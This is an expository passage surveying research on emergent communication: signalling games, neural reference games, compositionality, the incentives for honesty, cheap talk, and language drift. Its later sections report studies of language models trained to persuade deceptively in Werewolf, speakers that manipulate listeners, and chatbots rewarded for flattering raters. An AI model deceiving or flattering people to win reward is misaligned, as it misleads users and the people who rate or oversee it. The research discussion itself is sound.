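Unequal probabilities make signalling harder to learn even with two states. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a listener that ignores the signals and always chooses act 1 succeeds 90% of the time, so the players have little reward to gain from communicating. Skyrms reports that simulated urn learners in games of this kind sometimes reached a signalling system and sometimes ended in total pooling. Shearer writes in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025) that with more states, a rare state is the most likely to end up sharing a signal, since the players would seldom need a separate signal for it.

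### Changing how the agents learn

Urn learners get stuck partly because each success adds a ball but failures don't take any away. In the three-state example, using signal 1 for state 2 works half the time, so the learner keeps adding balls for it. Barrett and Zollman describe a rule that adds two balls after a success and removes one after a failure. With eight states, this rule raised the share of runs with a success rate above 87.5% from 41% to 89%.

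Other rules are certain to succeed. In probe and adjust, which Skyrms analyses, an agent usually repeats what it last did in the same situation but occasionally tries something else. It keeps the new choice if the reward is higher, goes back to the old one if the reward is lower, and tosses a coin between them if the reward is the same. Agents that learn this way always reach a signalling system if they have as many signals as states, even when the states are not equally likely.

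The coin toss lets the agents escape from partial pooling. Suppose the speaker uses signal 1 for states 1 and 2 and the listener always responds to it with act 1, so they always fail in state 2. If the speaker tries the spare signal 3 in state 2, the listener responds with act 3, and they fail again. The reward is the same, so the speaker tosses the coin and may keep the new signal. If the listener later tries act 2 in response to signal 3, they succeed and keep the improvement.

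The weakness of probe and adjust is that the agent judges a choice by a single outcome. In Skyrms's example, two slot machines pay out 90% and 50% of the time. An agent using probe and adjust plays the better one only 70% of the time, while an urn learner eventually plays it almost always. So a rule that is better for learning to signal may be worse for tasks in which the right choice sometimes fails.

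Catteeuw and Manderick (2014) proved that agents also reach optimal communication if they update only after a success and never abandon a choice that has worked. They predict this takes about N³ plays for N equally likely states. With eight states that is about 512 plays, whereas most urn learners still lacked a perfect code after a million.

In the usual version, the speaker draws only from the urn for the current state, so nothing stops two urns from filling up with the same signal. Shearer instead gives the speaker an urn for each signal, filled with balls for states. The speaker draws from the urns in a fixed order until a ball matches the current state, then sends that urn's signal. As an urn fills with balls for one state, the speaker becomes less likely to draw the others from it. Shearer proves that these agents reach a signalling system for any number of states and any probabilities.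 The game differs slightly from Lewis's, because a speaker that draws no match stays silent and earns nothing.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) finds that agents need to explore to learn, but that continued exploration can also prevent a perfect code. The speaker may never fully reveal what it knows, even when doing so would be best for both players.

### From urns to neural networks

An urn learner has a separate urn for each state, so it cannot use what it has learned about red balls when it first sees a blue one. Neural networks can detect similarities between states, which lets agents communicate about things they have never seen.

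In 2016, Jakob Foerster and colleagues compared two ways to train such agents. In one, each agent learned from reward alone and treated the others as part of its environment. In the other, gradients passed from the listener's network back through the communication channel to the speaker's.

Suppose the speaker sends the number 0.4 and the listener makes the wrong choice. With reward alone, the speaker learns only that the attempt failed. With gradients, the training program can calculate from the listener's network that a slightly higher number would have made the right choice more likely, and adjust the speaker accordingly. This largely solves the credit assignment problem for messages, but people can't learn from one another this way because it requires access to the listener's internal connections.

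Foerster and colleagues compared agents trained on reward alone with agents trained by passing gradients through their messages. The second group used continuous values as messages in training, which were converted to single bits for testing. Both groups learned to solve a puzzle in which three prisoners could communicate only through a light switch, but the agents trained with gradients learned faster. In a game that required agents to exchange information about handwritten digits over several steps, the agents trained on reward alone failed to learn.

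Two agents learned to communicate from reward alone in a reference game that Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni published in 2017. Both agents saw the same two photographs, and the speaker sent one symbol to tell the listener which was the target. The agents succeeded almost every time.

The agents could have used any difference between the images, such as brightness, so their symbols did not necessarily mean things like "dog" or "car". When Lazaridou and colleagues showed the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of object, the symbols matched human categories more closely. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni later found that agents in this type of game could communicate about images of random noise. The agents' internal representations closely matched each other but did not capture what the photographs showed.

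In 2022, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues expanded the game to include many more candidate images. Their speaker learned from reward, but their listener received the correct answer after each game. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), Vital, Sardinha and Melo trained the listener on reward as well. This listener learned more slowly but ended up more accurate. It also had an extra component that learned to predict the reward, so the result does not show that reward is better than correct answers. A network that had already learned to process images also helped their agents by supplying the inputs.

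### Do the messages have reusable parts?

Human languages are compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. With ten colour words and ten shape words, English speakers can describe a hundred kinds of object. A speaker with an unrelated signal for each kind would need a hundred signals and would have none for a new combination.

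In 2018, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained agents that developed a compositional code. The agents moved around a flat world with coloured landmarks. An agent might need to get another agent to a certain landmark, so it had to tell that agent where to go. The agents came to use separate symbols for the action, the agent and the landmark. But the researchers helped them considerably. All the agents shared one network, training passed gradients through both the messages and the simulated world, and the agents earned extra reward for reusing common symbols, which kept the vocabulary small.

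In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues tested how much help such agents need. They used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its properties by asking two one-symbol questions. The table shows how often the questioner got both properties right for objects left out of training.

| What the answering agent had | Both properties right |
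|---|---|
| 64 answer symbols | 25.6% |
| 12 answer symbols | 38.5% |
| 4 answer symbols and no memory of earlier questions | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent could give each object its own symbol and ignore the questions. Twelve symbols were enough to give each colour, shape and style its own word, but two answers in a row allowed 144 combinations, so the agent could still invent arbitrary labels for whole objects. With four symbols and no memory, its answer had to depend on the current question. The same symbol could then stand for a colour when the question was about colour and a shape when it was about shape.

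Kottur's results make sense given the agents' reward. In training, an arbitrary label for each object succeeds as often as a compositional description, so agents have no particular reason to invent words for properties unless memorising labels is impossible or much harder.

### Measuring compositionality

The most common measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar meanings have similar messages. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the Spearman correlation of the distances between meanings with the distances between their messages. This correlation compares the rank order of the two sets of distances.

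Suppose there are four objects and four two-letter messages. A regular code uses "ka" for a red ball, "ki" for a red box, "ma" for a blue ball and "mi" for a blue box. A mixed code swaps the messages for the two boxes, so the red box is "mi" and the blue box is "ki". The distance between two objects is the number of properties that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of letters that differ.

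| Pair | Objects | Regular code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball, red box | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red ball, blue ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red ball, blue box | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red box, blue ball | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red box, blue box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue ball, blue box | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the regular code, the two sets of distances match, so the topographic similarity is 1. For the mixed code, we convert the distances to ranks. In each column, the four 1s share the average rank of 2.5 and the two 2s share 5.5. The mean rank is 3.5, so each 1 has a deviation of −1 and each 2 has a deviation of 2. Multiplying these deviations pair by pair and adding the results gives −6. Dividing by 12, the sum of the squared deviations in either column, gives a correlation of −0.5.

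The mixed code is more orderly than this score suggests. Its second letter always shows the shape, with "a" for a ball and "i" for a box. Only the first letter is irregular, because "k" means red for balls and blue for boxes. Assigning the four messages at random would give an average score of 0, so this half-regular code scores worse than chance.

In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) look for such patterns directly. Their algorithm groups messages by a property of the image and finds positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It ignores positions where the symbol never varies. In the mixed code, it would find that both messages for balls end in "a", but no letter shared by both messages for red things. The method reduces the manual work of interpreting a code, but it can only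 find properties that the researchers listed.

Even a good measure of compositionality may not predict how well agents handle new combinations. In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents trained on a large enough variety of inputs could communicate about unseen combinations, and that more compositional codes did not generalise better. The mixed code suggests how this is possible, since its first letter has no fixed meaning but still follows a rule. The larger 2022 study also found that topographic similarity did not track generalisation on natural images.

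In the 2020 study, new agents also learned the more compositional codes more easily. This may help explain why human languages have reusable parts, since children have to be able to learn them. Two agents that never have to teach anyone else don't need a code that is easy to learn.

### More partners and unreliable channels

Agents that train only with each other may not share a code. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues placed two agents in a small grid with two items, where each agent could see only one item's score. To earn the reward, both had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. At each step, an agent could move and send one of four symbols. The agents had separate networks and learned only from reward, using PPO.

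Trained pairs succeeded 98.7% of the time, but an agent playing with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's signals without using them itself. One might use symbol 2 to report a high score while the other used symbol 3, which worked as long as they played with each other.

Training three agents together raised an agent's success rate with a copy of itself to 94.4%. Training two agents but sometimes pairing an agent with itself raised it to 96.8%. The agents' messages also became more alike. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that a shared code becomes the best strategy when an agent has several partners, although each agent could in principle learn to understand a different code from every partner.

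In another experiment, 15 agents formed a ring and each trained only with its two neighbours. When training included self-play, agents farther apart in the ring sent gradually less similar messages and had less success together. Human dialects can vary across a region in much the same way.

In a 2022 study, Chaabouni and colleagues found that larger populations did not automatically produce better codes. This is compatible with the foraging result, because each agent in the 2022 study either spoke or listened, whereas the foraging agents did both. Having more partners can stop an agent from speaking one code and understanding another, a problem that cannot arise for agents that only speak or only listen.

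Vital and colleagues changed the communication channel instead of the number of partners. Their speaker described a photograph with ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the listener chose among up to 4,096 images. During training, the researchers hid some of the symbols at random. The speaker did not know which symbols were hidden and was told only whether the listener had chosen correctly.

With half the symbols hidden, agents trained on noisy messages chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 6% for agents trained on complete messages. Both kinds of agent scored 97% when nothing was hidden. The noise had led the agents to spread information across the message, so the listener could often choose correctly from only part of it. This was possible because ten symbols allow about 10 trillion messages, far more than were needed for the dataset's roughly one million images.

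Vital and colleagues call this implicit repair, because the speaker prevents a misunderstanding instead of correcting it after the listener asks for clarification. The improvement was specific to the kind of noise the agents had practised with. When the researchers distorted the images instead of hiding symbols, agents trained with hidden symbols did no better than the others.

Training with more candidate images also helped. Agents trained with 16 images at a time chose correctly among 4,096 only 39% of the time, even with complete messages, while agents trained with 1,024 scored 97%. With only a few alternatives, a vague description is usually enough to earn the reward.

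### Does a working code amount to a language?

A working code shows that one agent's messages contain information that another can use to achieve a goal. This is functional competence, but often for only one task and one partner. It requires very little formal competence, since two urn learners can communicate perfectly with two signals and no grammar.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues make the larger claim that their agents' codes had five hallmark features of human language, including displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not present. In a second game, agents had to collect two items in the order in which they had appeared, and could exchange messages only when they were next to each other. The researchers could predict better than chance from the messages when and where an item had appeared, which is good evidence that the agents communicated about the past. But the researchers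 go further than this evidence when they compare the messages to time adverbials such as "yesterday". English speakers can use "yesterday" about any event, and nobody tested whether these agents could use their signals for anything except the items in this game.

The claim of compositionality has a similar weakness. It rests on topographic similarity, which rose with the number of agents before levelling off. But the highest score came from a pair trained with self-play, and Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a code may suit only those two agents. Testing a code with new combinations, partners and tasks would give stronger evidence than a high score in the original game.

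These games also do not test whether agents would make accurate assertions when a false one could earn them more. The speaker and listener receive the same reward, so a speaker that misleads its partner lowers its own reward.

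## Why would a learning agent speak, listen or tell the truth?

Agents that receive the same reward have a good reason to communicate once they share a code. Until then, speaking and listening bring no reward, so many agents never start. Researchers have got them started by rewarding them for sending varied messages, reacting to messages or influencing one another. None of these rewards requires a message to be true. Telling the truth increases a speaker's reward when the speaker benefits from a well-informed listener, but can reduce it when their interests conflict.

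### Why shared reward may not be enough

An agent benefits from speaking only if another listens, and from listening only if messages carry information. In the simplest signalling game, urn learners overcome this problem by reinforcing chance successes. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* why this often fails in other tasks. If the listener has a single best action without any messages, it should ignore messages that are only slightly informative.

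Take the two-state game in which state 1 occurs 90% of the time, and suppose the speaker starts to favour signal B in state 2, using it 60% of the time there and 40% of the time in state 1. When the listener receives B, the probability of state 2 is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%.

Act 1 is still the better choice. If the speaker is equally reliable in both states, the listener should start responding to B only when the speaker uses the right signal more than 90% of the time. Until then, the speaker gains nothing by becoming more reliable. Training often includes a bonus for varied output, which helps agents explore but makes this problem worse by pushing the speaker back towards random signals.

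Eccles and colleagues found this failure in a simple task. The speaker saw one handwritten digit, the listener saw another, and both earned a reward if the listener gave the sum. The speaker could send any of 20 signals, twice as many as it needed. Agents trained on this reward alone did not learn to communicate in any of 50 runs. The listener gave the correct sum about 10% of the time, which it can achieve by guessing the speaker's digit.

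### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than a blank message would.

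An agent shows positive listening when a message changes its behaviour, even if the change isn't useful. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak requirement. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, loosens it further by also counting an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. That version is harder to test because the agent's actions may not show that it listened.

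Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal even when nobody listens. In their games, two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action. Each agent had a payoff table that determined how much it earned. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see both tables.

An agent's messages can reveal its next action even when sending them brings no benefit. In games where each agent had two actions, the messages scored 0.20 on a measure of how much they revealed about the sender's next action, where 0 means nothing. The score was still 0.20 when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so the agents could not have learned to signal because it helped. In 89% of these games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action. With eight actions per agent, this was true in 99.9% of games.

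The signalling was a by-product of the network's design. Each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message. Training organised these layers around the best action, so the message also reflected the action. Messages scored 0.17 even when the part of the network that produced them received no training, but only 0.03 when a separate network produced them. The listener also had little need for messages, since it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

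A correlation between messages and actions is therefore weak evidence of communication. Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring the causal influence of communication by changing a message and checking whether the listener acts differently in the same situation. Averaging across situations can hide listening. If a speaker truthfully announces its action, the listener's best response may be act 1 in one game and act 2 in the next, so the message and the response look unrelated when the games are averaged together. Removing the messages is also an unreliable test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained no useful information.

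In a reference game, these checks matter less because the listener cannot reliably find the target without information from the speaker. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that the checks become important in more complex tasks, where communication is helpful but not essential.

### Getting agents to start

Eccles and colleagues turned these measures into extra training objectives. Their bias for positive signalling encourages a speaker to use all its signals overall but to be more predictable in any given situation. It builds on the mutual information between signal and situation:

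information = entropy of signals overall − average entropy of signals within a situation.

Entropy measures unpredictability. The information a speaker's signals carry about the state is their overall entropy minus their average entropy within a state. If two states are equally likely and a speaker always says A in state 1 and B in state 2, its signals have 1 bit of entropy overall and none within a state, so they carry 1 bit of information. A speaker that chooses between A and B by coin toss has 1 bit of entropy both overall and within each state, and one that always says A has zero for both, so neither conveys any information. Training directly on this difference worked poorly, so Eccles and colleagues aimed for moderate unpredictability within a state instead of none.

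The bias for positive listening rewards a listener for acting differently because of messages. A second predictor learns what the listener would do without messages, and the bonus grows with the difference between that prediction and how the listener acts after receiving one. If a listener choosing between left and right goes left 90% of the time after a message but would go left 50% of the time without it, the probability of each action differs by 0.4, for a total difference of 0.8.

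They also tested both biases in a game called Treasure Hunt. One agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which agents learned to communicate usefully.

| Bias | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
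| Both | 100% | 94% |

The biases help because a bias in one agent gives the other something to learn from. With a bias for listening, the speaker was the first to have something to gain from using the channel, and the listener followed. With a bias for signalling, the order was reversed. Neither bias gives signals a useful meaning. A speaker can satisfy the signalling bias by reporting something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to messages make a listener worse at its task.

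Shared reward then shaped what the agents communicated, though often not very well. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the agent that could see the treasure reported only on the rightmost tunnel. Its partner did listen to these messages. When the researchers replaced them with a constant signal for that tunnel, the partner reached it in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

### Rewarding a speaker for its influence

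Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reward for changing what others did. An intrinsic motivation is a reward that comes from the learner's own activity instead of the task. The total reward was

α × task reward + β × influence,

where α and β set the weight of each part.

To calculate influence, the training program compares what the listener is likely to do after the actual message with what it would do, on average, after the messages the speaker might have sent. Suppose the listener goes left 90% of the time after A and 10% after B, and the speaker uses each signal half the time. On average, the listener goes left 50% of the time. If the speaker says A, its influence is the KL divergence between 90/10 and 50/50:

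0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

If the listener ignores messages, the influence is 0.

Jaques and colleagues tested this reward in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents collected apples for themselves but did better as a group if they cooperated. In the first experiment, agents had no message channel and could influence others only through their actions. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signaled the presence of apples that another agent could not see.

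In a second experiment, agents could also send symbols. Agents rewarded for influence learned faster and, for most of training, collected more apples as a group than agents whose messages were trained on task reward alone. In Cleanup, the best results came from training messages on influence alone, with α set to 0. The comparison used five runs of the best settings for each method.

A speaker can influence a listener without informing it. In the example above, a speaker that tosses a coin between A and B still sends the listener left or right, so it earns the full 0.37 without telling the listener anything about the world. Jaques and colleagues reply that the listener learns only from task reward, so it will stop responding to messages that don't help it. They also found that agents tended to earn more when messages influenced them more, as one would expect if the messages were useful.

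This argument explains why influence should become informative over time, but not how a speaker first gains influence over a listener that ignores it. Eccles and colleagues tried a similar reward in both of their tasks. On digit sums, it led to communication in none of 50 runs, and the speaker seemed unable to gain any influence. In Treasure Hunt, it did not significantly improve results. An influence reward may therefore work best when the listener already has some reason to react to the speaker's messages.

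### Curiosity, helpfulness and survival

A learner can also have reasons to vocalise before it has anything to communicate. In 2014, Clément Moulin-Frier, Sao Mai Nguyen and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer simulated an infant that chose which sounds to practise according to how fast it was improving at them. If its error on one kind of sound falls from 0.8 to 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.3. It gets almost no reward for practising sounds it has mastered or sounds that are still too hard.

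The simulated infant first learned to produce voice, then practised simple vowel-like sounds, and later moved on to syllables. Once it was skilled enough, it also made progress by imitating others, so it shifted from exploring alone to imitating them. Curiosity can explain why a learner practises speech sounds and when it starts copying them. But the reward from curiosity does not depend on a listener understanding, so it gives the learner no reason to use a sound to inform someone.

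The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks people communicate largely because they want to help others and share experiences with them. In *Origins of Human Communication* (2008), he describes three basic motives: requesting, informing and sharing feelings or attitudes. Requesting benefits the speaker directly, and apes that live with people learn to point to request things. Informing benefits the listener, and Tomasello argues that apes rarely do it, while human infants do it before they can talk.

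Some of his evidence comes from experiments he ran with Ulf Liszkowski and others. Twelve-month-old infants pointed to an object that an adult was looking for, although they showed little sign of wanting it themselves. In another study, infants seemed satisfied only when the adult showed interest and looked at both them and the object. These results are hard to explain if infants point only to get things. They are weaker evidence against learning from reward, because a year of smiles and attention could have made pointing rewarding in itself.

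In terms of reward, a wish to help means that the listener's success counts towards the speaker's own reward. The agents in the digit task have this motive because their designers gave both the same reward. Tomasello tries to explain why humans would have it without a designer by looking at the cooperative way of life of early humans.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, start from the speaker's own survival instead. They argue that language belongs to an agent's life only if the agent has a body that bears the consequences of its actions, it takes part in interactions that change both sides, and its continued existence is at risk. They say an ordinary chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations meets none of these conditions in full, however fluent it is.

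Their experiment tests something much narrower, whether a simulated agent can learn which response is likely to get protection from which partner. The agent starts with a health of 350, which can only fall. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a polite or businesslike request. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse but appeal anyway, or refuse silently. The partner then either protects it from damage or doesn't. The agent doesn't have to learn the wording of each option, which is fixed, or how damage affects its body, which it knows in advance.

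Agents learned opposite habits from partners with opposite preferences. They also lived about 5% to 6% longer when they used what they had learned about request styles and individual partners than when they pooled all their experience. But survival was not necessary for this learning. Chen and Chen ran versions in which the agent earned points for protection and its health either returned to its earlier value after each turn or never changed. The agent still had a working map from requests to replies, and the right reply still raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points.

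Only the agents with lasting damage carried a benefit from one turn to the next, which follows almost directly from the design because resetting health removes any difference in health. The experiment therefore shows how survival can give messages value, but not whether an agent must be vulnerable to learn or use language. It also provides little evidence about honesty. The partners responded to the style of the request and the agent's reply, not to the agent's health, so a healthy agent could appeal for protection as effectively as one close to death.

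### What makes messages short?

People tend to use short words for common meanings, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether neural networks also develop this pattern when they communicate. A speaker network had to identify one of 1,000 inputs to a listener network, using messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common input came up 13% of the time, and the rarest came up a thousand times less often.

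The networks used their longest messages, at or near the 30-symbol limit, for the most common inputs, which is the opposite of what people do. Most messages were long. In one version, the speaker had 40 symbols, including one that marked the end of a message. It could have given every input its own message of at most three symbols, counting the end marker, since there are 1 + 39 + 39² = 1,561 such messages.

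Chaabouni and colleagues trace the effect to the listener. Untrained speakers showed no preference for long messages, but the listener's network could tell long ones apart more easily. Extra symbols carried no penalty, so the speaker had no incentive to keep messages short. Making the most common messages distinct also affects the reward most often, which may explain why they became the longest. People show a similar tendency in experiments where long messages take no more effort than short ones.

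Penalizing length was enough to restore the human pattern. Removing a symbol from the most common message reduces the average message length a thousand times as much as removing one from the rarest, so the penalty acts most strongly on common messages. But too strong a penalty can damage grammar, as it did in Stöpler and colleagues' telegraphic summaries.

### When speaker and listener want different things

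So far, an informative message has mostly helped both sides. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses cases where it doesn't. It studies cheap talk, which means messages that don't in themselves reduce the speaker's payoff or commit the speaker to anything.

In their best-known example, the speaker sees a number t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener sees only the speaker's message and chooses a number a. The listener loses (a − t)², so it wants to match t exactly. The speaker loses (a − t − b)², so it wants the listener to choose a number that is too high by b, the speaker's bias.

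Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the listener believed exact reports, a speaker that saw 0.5 would say 0.6. A listener that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the speaker would then do better by saying 0.7. Exact reports therefore can't stay credible, but the speaker can still be credible if it is vague, saying "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

The listener's best response to each message is the middle of the range it indicates, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When t is at the boundary of 0.3, the speaker's ideal choice is 0.4, halfway between these two responses. The speaker prefers 0.15 when t is lower and 0.65 when t is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which range t is in.

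Three messages would not work. At any boundary, the speaker's ideal has to be halfway between the listener's two responses, so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. The widths must add up to 1, but three ranges with widths w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8 would add up to more than 1.2. With two ranges, w + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.3. In general, the maximum number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

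| Speaker's bias | Most messages that can carry information |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | none |

Both players would prefer more honesty than this. With a bias of 0.1, the listener's average loss is 0.083 without communication, 0.031 with two messages and 0 with exact reports. The speaker's average loss is always 0.01 higher than the listener's, so the speaker would also do best with exact reports. But once the listener trusts such reports, the speaker gains by exaggerating each one.

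The model shows which codes could last, but not whether learners would find them. Total pooling could also last, however small the bias. Learners therefore face the starting problem again, and a conflict of interest makes it worse because they have less to gain from solving it.

### Selfish agents that learn to communicate

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Kris Cao and colleagues had two learning agents divide a set of items that each valued differently, without knowing the other's values. The agents could make formal proposals and also send symbols with no fixed meaning, so they had to develop any meanings themselves. Other researchers have trained negotiating agents that began with English, which then decayed.

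Agents rewarded only for their own share learned to negotiate through proposals but did not use the symbols effectively. Agents rewarded for their combined result learned to use them. Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that language needs cooperation to emerge.

Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues showed in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) that this conclusion was too strong. They adapted Crawford and Sobel's game to a circle to vary the conflict smoothly from none to complete. Selfish agents learned to communicate when their interests partly overlapped, and communicated more when the overlap was larger. They also learned to communicate in a slightly changed version of Cao's negotiation game, in which communicating could benefit both agents.

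Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish successful communication from manipulation, in which a speaker changes the listener's behaviour to its own advantage and leaves the listener worse off than it would be without messages. Causal influence is high in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show which one occurred.

### Rewarding language models for persuasion

A language model has already learned from text what words mean, and other models already respond to them, so it does not face the same starting problem. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by training models directly to influence other players. In games such as Werewolf and Avalon, players have secret roles, discuss their suspicions in public and vote. Depending on their role, they win by exposing the truth or hiding it.

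Rewarding a model only for winning did not work reliably. In one version of Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A win depends on many statements, votes and other players' mistakes, so it is hard to determine how much each action contributed.

A reward for changing votes worked better. In one task, the model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. The model chose an innocent target and earned a reward when the other players voted for that target instead of the werewolf. Across five models, the share of votes for the chosen target rose by between 2.1% and 28.7%. The largest increase came with a 48% rise in the werewolf team's win rate.

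In another task, a model wrote one message for or against a proposed team. The other players voted before and after reading it, which separates the message's effect from what they already thought. After training, all five models moved the group's decision in the intended direction more often, by between 10.6% and 21.3%. These figures need replication, because parts of the paper are preliminary and it describes one curve from a different task as a placeholder.

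The Minion's reward discourages honesty, since a Minion that truthfully identifies the werewolf will probably lose. Players on the good side win by persuading the group of something true, but they also have to know what is true. Persuasion without an accurate belief can unite the group against the wrong player. Zhang and colleagues prompted models on this side to plan their influence, to work out the hidden roles, or to do both. One model, Qwen3-4B, won 21% of its games without these prompts, 12% when prompted only to plan its influence, and 34% when prompted to do both.

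To keep influence honest, Jaques and colleagues relied on listeners learning to ignore messages that didn't help them. The listeners in Zhang and colleagues' tasks could not learn this from one game to the next because training never updated them. Even listeners that did learn would struggle to ignore only the Minion, since they don't know which player it is and most other players have reason to be honest.

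Training favours honesty when a false message reduces the speaker's own reward. In the digit task, the speaker and listener both lose the reward if the speaker misreports its digit. A speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still do best by telling the truth vaguely, as long as the listener keeps adjusting to what it is told. But if the speaker's reward depends only on the listener's reaction, and the listener can neither check the message nor learn from being misled, training favours whatever message produces the rewarded reaction. People who rate a chatbot's answers are sometimes in this listener's position, and they may reward the chatbot for flattering them.

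## Why does an agent's language drift when only results are rewarded?

An agent that starts out speaking English may gradually stop when its reward depends only on results, a change researchers call language drift. A private code that works as well as English earns the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to keep using English. Several methods reduce drift, but they require extra data or training, or make the agent somewhat less successful at the task. The problem now also affects reasoning models, which are rewarded for their final answers but not for the long texts they write first.

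### How two instructions can swap meanings

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a very small case in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the executor pushes red for the triangle or blue for the square. This is the two-state signalling game with English phrases as the signals, so a code that swaps the two phrases' meanings earns as much reward as English.

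Suppose the executor knows some English and pushes the named button 70% of the time. The instructor hasn't learned the task yet and names the right button only 20% of the time. The instructor gradually improves, because naming the right button works more often than naming the wrong one. But the executor learns to disobey, because four instructions in five are wrong. In Jacob and colleagues' equations, each agent changes at a rate that depends on how far the other is from 50%:

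change in instructor's accuracy ∝ executor's obedience − 0.5

change in executor's obedience ∝ instructor's accuracy − 0.5

At first the executor's obedience falls faster than the instructor's accuracy rises, because the instructor's starting accuracy of 20% is further from 50% than the executor's starting obedience of 70%. By the time obedience reaches 50%, accuracy has risen only to about 28%. From then on, both agents move towards the swapped code. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two starting probabilities add up to less than 1.

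The instructor's mistakes were about the task, but they changed what the executor took the words to mean. If the executor had been unable to learn, the instructor would have learned to use the words in their English sense, because that works with a listener who obeys 70% of the time.

### Drift in form, meaning and interpretation

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Its experiments used a reference game in which the speaker described one of two cartoon scenes. Most speakers first learned to write captions from human examples, then from reward alongside a listener that was also learning.

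- Structural drift damages fluency and grammar. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word.
- Semantic drift changes what words refer to. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift changes how a listener has to interpret a message. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it meant, but the trained listener chose correctly.

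In the last example, the English is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker.

They measure structural drift by how low a probability a language model assigns to the message, and semantic drift by how low a probability a captioning model assigns to it given the target scene. The second measure also penalises bad grammar, so it doesn't isolate meaning. They measure pragmatic drift by comparing how often the speaker succeeds with its training partner and how often it succeeds with people. The table shows this comparison for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would succeed half the time.

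| Speaker | Success with partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner, learned choice of caption | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioner, choice based on a model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

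Reward made the captioning speaker slightly better at communicating with its partner but much worse at communicating with people. The network stored its English in the same connections that the reward was changing, so learning the task damaged its English. A KL penalty prevented only part of the damage.

The last two speakers kept their captioning network unchanged. It proposed 20 captions, and a separate component learned from reward which one to send. This protects grammar, because the speaker can only send captions that the original network would write. It protects meaning less well, since the speaker that used "tree" for the ground was of this type. The method also needs at least one of the 20 captions to suit the task. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have little to do with the situation.

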